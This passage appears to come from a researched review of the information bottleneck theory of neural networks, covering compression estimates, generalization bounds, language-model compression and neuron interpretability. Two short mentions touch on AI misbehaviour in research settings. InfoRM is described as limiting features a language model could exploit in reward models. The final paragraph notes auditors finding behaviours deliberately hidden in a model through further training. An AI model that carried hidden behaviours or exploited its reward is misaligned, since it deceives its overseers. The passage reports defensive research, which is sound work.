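Other studies have reported compression in larger networks. Shwartz-Ziv cites Darlow and Storkey, who trained a generative model to reconstruct images from the layers of a ResNet and saw information rise briefly and then fall for longer. But their method estimates a lower bound, which can fall while the information itself stays the same. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) also note that mutual information between high-dimensional vectors is hard to estimate. Westphal and colleagues (2025) redefined the bottleneck and found compression in ReLU networks under the new definition. Their measure may be more useful, but the result cannot show that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby were right about compression as originally defined.

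Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by building the rounding into the network. They trained networks in which each unit rounded its activation to one of at most 256 values and passed the result to the next layer. The information is then finite, and on the 12-bit task one can compute it exactly. Each layer's 256 values covered that layer's own range of activity in the current epoch, so the objection to using a single range for all layers and epochs does not apply. The rounded networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

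Over 50 runs, the tanh network compressed in its output layer and last hidden layer, while the earlier layers stayed nearly constant. The ReLU network also compressed in its output layer, but Lorenzen and colleagues saw no compression phase in its hidden layers. In the last hidden layer, information rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs. These results partly support both sides. Compression in a tanh network need not be an artifact of bins added afterwards, but on this task it depends on the activation function.

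On MNIST, the same method found small compression phases in a ReLU network that had only two units in its last hidden layer and reached about 90 per cent accuracy. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95 per cent, and the information in their hidden layers stayed at its maximum throughout training. Even exact information values are therefore of little use for studying larger networks, unless the rounding is coarse enough to harm performance. When each unit was limited to 16 values on the 12-bit task, more layers lost information, but the network also fitted the data less well.

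Networks whose units take only two values also allow exact counting, but studies of them reach different conclusions about the fitting and compression phases. Geiger reports that Raj and colleagues found that all layers fitted and compressed at the same time. Nguyen and Choi used units that switch on at random, with probabilities set by the previous layer, and found that information about the input rose throughout training. It rose even when they added a term to the training objective that rewarded compression.

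### Geometric compression

Geiger tabulated 20 sets of experiments on the information plane. Six found compression, five did not, and nine gave mixed results. One of the five was by Shwartz-Ziv himself, with Alexander Alemi, on infinitely wide networks. Geiger argued that results from different estimators often do not contradict one another, because the estimators measure different quantities even when the plots have the same axis labels. Many of the estimators detect geometric compression, in which a layer's activity bunches into a smaller region or into tight clusters.

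Geiger's example has 512 inputs in four equally common classes. If every input lands in its own bin, the measured I(X;T) is 9 bits. If each class gathers into a cluster that fits inside its own bin, I(X;T) falls to 2 bits, while I(T;Y) stays at 2 bits. If all the clusters then shrink into a single bin, both values fall to zero. In each case the inputs may still produce 512 different activations, which would mean that no information has been lost. The kernel estimator behaves in much the same way, with the width of the assumed noise replacing the bin width. Clustering by class can account for both the fitting and compression phases, since separating the classes raises I(T;Y) and tightening each cluster lowers I(X;T).

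Goldfeld and colleagues reached a similar view in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They added noise to the network during both training and measurement, so that the information was finite and described the network they had trained. This information fell when inputs of the same class moved closer together, and it could rise and fall several times in one training run. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which limits how far a layer can stretch or shrink its input, prevented compression in tanh networks. Shwartz-Ziv says that their ReLU networks also compressed, but Geiger lists compression only with tanh.

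On this reading, the tanh networks of 2017 did change, even if they lost no information in the strict sense. Clustering is a more interesting change than uniform shrinking because it alters which inputs lie close together relative to the rest. The next layer can undo uniform shrinking by scaling up its weights, as in the rescaling example. An estimator that adjusts to the size of the activity removes the effect of shrinking, so Geiger attributes the compression that Chelombiev and colleagues found with scaled noise to clustering.

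The information plane can also fail to show clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the standard design for images, tend to cluster their inputs too. But when they measured one with only two bins per unit, the measured information stayed near its maximum, because the layers had so many units that nearly every image still had its own combination of bins.

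## Whether compression explains generalization or helps interpret networks

A network could compress its input and generalize well without the compression causing the generalization. Tishby's argument for a causal link predates the 2017 experiment and relies on a bound that he and Zaslavsky took from earlier work on learning the bottleneck from samples.

### The finite-sample bound

A training set gives only an estimate of how much information a layer holds about the label. The estimate tends to be too high, because chance regularities in a small sample look like information. For a representation with K codewords, a label with |Y| possible values and n training examples, the bound that Tishby and Zaslavsky used limits the excess to a term of order

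K|Y|/√n.

They then replaced K with 2^I(X;T), which they regarded as the effective number of codewords. A layer that holds 5 bits about the input would count as having 32 codewords, no matter how many it actually has.

With two labels, a million examples and a constant of 1 in front of the term, an I(X;T) of 10 bits gives an error term of 1,024 × 2/1,000, or about 2.05 bits, which is useless because the label holds at most 1 bit. At 5 bits the term is 0.064. Discarding one bit about the input therefore reduces the term as much as collecting four times as many examples. Discarding too much also removes information about the label, so the best level of compression depends on the sample size. The raw input takes so many values that the bound guarantees nothing about it, and Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that compression is necessary for generalization.

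A large value of the bound allows a large error but does not imply one, because the bound covers the worst case. A network may do well on data with a favourable structure even when the bound is useless. The bound also applies to the error in an estimate of mutual information, not to the share of new examples that the network gets wrong.

Replacing K is a heuristic, and it can fail. Suppose the labels are coin flips unrelated to the input, so the true I(T;Y) is zero, and a layer sends 99 per cent of inputs to one codeword and spreads the rest evenly over about a million others. Its I(X;T) is 0.28 bits, and the formula bounds the error at about 0.002 bits. But in a million training examples, about 10,000 get rare codewords, and nearly all of these have a codeword that no other example shares. A codeword that occurs once seems to determine its label, so the estimate of I(T;Y) is near 0.01 bits,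 about four times the bound.

### What a valid bound requires

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues later conjectured a similar bound on the generalization gap, the difference between a network's average loss on new data and on its training data. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues constructed a counterexample. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) explain that the conjecture fails for ordinary training because it treats the layer as fixed in advance, whereas training chooses the layer using the data.

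A lookup table shows that a layer can compress its inputs heavily without generalizing. Suppose a layer maps each training input to a codeword for its correct label, and every other input to the codeword for label 0. If the possible inputs far outnumber the training examples, nearly every new input gets the same codeword, and I(X;T) is close to zero. The network makes no errors on the training data, but if there are two equally common labels, it is wrong on about half of new inputs.

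Kawaguchi and colleagues first proved a bound for a layer that does not depend on the training data, such as one that someone trained earlier on another dataset. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is with high probability at most

√((I(X;T|Y) + 1)/n).

Here I(X;T|Y) is I(X;T) − I(T;Y), the information T holds about the input beyond what it holds about the label. Ten bits of it enter the formula as 10, where the conjecture would have used an exponential of the number of bits. A layer can also reduce I(X;T|Y) to zero while keeping all the information about the label, which is impossible for I(X;T).

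For a layer learned from the training data, the bound needs a second term:

√((I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1)/n).

S is the training set and φ is the learned map from the input to the layer, so I(φ;S) measures how much the map depends on the particular training examples. For the lookup table, the first term is small and the second is large, because the table stores the training labels. The theorem assumes a bounded loss, independent examples from the same distribution as the new data, and finitely many possible inputs and maps, as on any digital computer. It holds for every layer, so one may use the layer with the lowest bound.

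Kawaguchi and colleagues also extended the result to networks whose mutual information is infinite. They compute the information from binned activity and add a term for how much the binning changes the loss. Coarser bins lower the measured information but raise the added term, so choosing convenient bins is no longer enough to make a network look better.

The theorem shows that compression is one way to control the gap, but Kawaguchi and colleagues write that it is neither the only way nor a necessary one. The bound's second term, I(φ;S), can also be very large. With full-batch gradient descent from a fixed starting point, the training set fully determines the weights. If different training sets lead to different maps, I(φ;S) is nearly equal to the training set's entropy, which grows roughly in proportion to n. The bound then stops shrinking as the data grow, however much the layer compresses.

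Kawaguchi and colleagues tested whether the terms track generalization in practice by training 540 image networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, varying the architecture, batch size and weight decay. They added noise to the networks' activity only when measuring it, and compared several quantities with the gap between training and test loss.

| Quantity | Linear correlation with the gap | Rank correlation with the gap |
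|---|---|---|
| I(X;T\|Y), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| I(X;T\|Y), lowest layer value | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Information the whole network holds about S | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Both terms of the bound, lowest layer value | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Networks that held more surplus information about their input thus tended to have larger gaps. Adding the second term made the relation much more linear, but average compression alone ranked the networks almost as well. These correlations do not show that compression reduced the gap, since weight decay, for instance, could have reduced both the surplus information and the gap.

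### Generalization without compression, and compression without generalization

Saxe and colleagues looked for networks in which compression and generalization do not occur together. They began with linear networks, for which both the generalization error and the mutual information have exact formulas if a fixed amount of Gaussian noise is added to the hidden layer for the measurement. A "teacher" network multiplied 100 random inputs by fixed weights and added noise to the result. A "student" network with a hidden layer of 100 units learned to imitate the teacher from examples.

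One student network generalized well and another overfitted badly, but I(X;T), the information about the input, did not fall in either. The paper attributes the overfitting to having as many examples as inputs, yet it lists 100 of each for both students, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The comparison still shows that information about the input can change in similar ways during training in two networks that perform very differently on new data.

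They also trained tanh networks on 30 per cent of the patterns in the 12-bit task. The layers compressed substantially, but the networks still overfitted modestly. This is only weak evidence against Tishby's account, since Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already seen compression destroy label information when training on 5 per cent of the patterns. The linear and ReLU networks that generalized without compressing are harder to reconcile with it, unless one rejects both sides' measurements.

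Saxe and colleagues tested the intuition that a good network must ignore irrelevant information, using a teacher network that gave 70 of its 100 inputs a weight of zero. In the student's hidden layer, information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the relevant ones grew. The student learned to discard irrelevant information during fitting, but the horizontal axis of the information plane did not show this because it measures total information about the input, which kept rising.

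In these experiments, every input varied by the same amount. Saxe and colleagues acknowledged that in real tasks the inputs that vary most may also be the most relevant, but did not investigate that case.

### Compression in language models

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) studied this question in large language models. They examined pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They mainly studied the OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose developers had released copies saved during training.

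Binning each unit separately would take too much memory in models of this size. Conklin and colleagues instead scaled each activity vector to length 1 and divided it among 100 random directions according to how close it was to each. Averaging over many vectors gives 100 proportions, whose entropy is their estimate of H(T). Their estimate of I(X;T) is this entropy minus the average entropy for vectors that share the same input. In most of the analysis, X is a single token and Y is the next one, though some results use up to four tokens on each side. They averaged the values over all layers, so each model is one point in the plane.

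The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models followed the two phases, first gaining information about the output and then, as the loss levelled off, losing information about the input. The smallest model completed the fitting phase but then fluctuated and moved away from the supposed optimum. Size alone does not explain the difference. In another family, Pythia, the 1.4-billion model showed both phases, while the 6.9-billion model was still gaining information late in training, perhaps because it had been trained on too little text. With three or four tokens of context, the OLMo2 7-billion model lost information about the input and the output together, unlike the networks of 2017.

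Conklin and colleagues describe the larger models as approaching optimal compression. They compare the models with the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) because they could not compute the true optimal curve for models of this size. The data processing inequality puts every representation on or below this line, but only if T is computed from X alone. A language model computes T from all the preceding text, so if X is only the latest token, T can hold information about the next token that X does not, and the line is no longer a strict limit.

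Across 47 models, average performance on six benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), compared with −0.38 for I(X;T) alone and 0.08 for I(T;Y) alone. The ratio did not predict performance on the one benchmark that tested how well models follow precise instructions (correlation 0.07).

The estimator solves only part of the measurement problem. It uses directions alone, so an overall increase in activity cannot change the result, and Shwartz-Ziv's complaint about fixed bins does not apply. But the values are finite only because 100 overlapping bins cannot separate vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Using 50 directions changed the values but not the two-phase pattern. The fall in I(X;T) is therefore better evidence of geometric compression than of lost information.

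The correlation also does not establish causation. Better training data could both improve a model's benchmark scores and make its representations more compact. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations that adjust for the number of parameters, but this does not remove differences in data or training recipe. Testing causation would require changing a model's compression while holding the rest of its training fixed.

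### Building a bottleneck into the network

Conklin and colleagues also offer their method as a way to interpret a whole model. One can replace X with any label and estimate how much information about that label the model retains. When the label was which of two answers people preferred, the amount of information retained had a correlation of 0.76 with benchmark performance. Such an estimate can show that a model retains a distinction, but not where in the model the distinction is or how the model uses it.

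The evidence suggests that ordinary training does not remove all irrelevant information. This makes networks harder to interpret, because information that remains in a late layer may not matter to the prediction. The narrow layer that Kolchinsky and colleagues measured on MNIST kept far more information about the image than was needed to identify the digit. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also found that irrelevant information can survive in late layers.

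An engineer who wants a compressed representation can instead build the bottleneck into training, as Alemi and colleagues did in 2016 with the deep variational information bottleneck. For each input, the network outputs a distribution p(t|x), usually a Gaussian, and draws T from it at random. Training minimises the average of

−log₂ q(y|t) + (1/β) D[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)],

where q(y|t) is the network's predicted probability of the correct label and r(t) is a reference distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. The first term penalises poor predictions. The average of the second divergence equals I(X;T) plus the divergence of p(t) from r(t), so it can never be less than I(X;T), and pushing it down limits the information.

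The variational method does not depend on the claim that ordinary networks compress, and Saxe and colleagues themselves suggested that the bottleneck principle could produce new training algorithms of this kind. Its success is also not evidence for that claim, because its training objective explicitly rewards compression, while the 2017 theory holds that networks compress without such a reward. InfoRM (2024) applies the method to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. It aims to discard features unrelated to those preferences, so that a language model trained on the scores has fewer of them to exploit.

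Concept bottleneck models use the word "bottleneck" in a different sense. They route the prediction through units trained to represent concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour, so that a user can inspect and correct each concept. Unless training also limits the information in those units, a unit that predicts wing colour accurately can carry other details about the picture, in which case the concept's name only partly describes what the unit contributes.

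### Whether single neurons can be read

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby judged it meaningless to interpret single neurons, because networks with quite different weights ended near the same points in the information plane. This inference is weak. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what each unit computes, and a layer of 12 units has about 479 million such orderings. Even if the units in two networks compute different things, each may still have a clear function in its own network. The information plane cannot show whether single units are interpretable, because mixing a layer's units together by an invertible map leaves the layer's mutual information unchanged.

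Researchers had a separate reason to doubt interpretations based on single neurons, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that represent a layer's activity using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

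Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures were extensions of one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single job.

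*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer tests on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many "expert" blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. A second model, given a short written description of a neuron, could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Some neurons still had several unrelated functions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result, that neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders did.

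How one interprets a neuron can also depend on whether one looks at what activates it or at what it adds to the computation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the answer "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

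These results contradict the claim that single neurons are meaningless, at least for the models studied, but they do not make a network easy to understand one neuron at a time. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the necessary share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply has not yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent figure, but its count suggests that a complete account of even one prediction would be very long, however clear each neuron is.

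Individual neurons are nonetheless useful for narrower purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model through further training.
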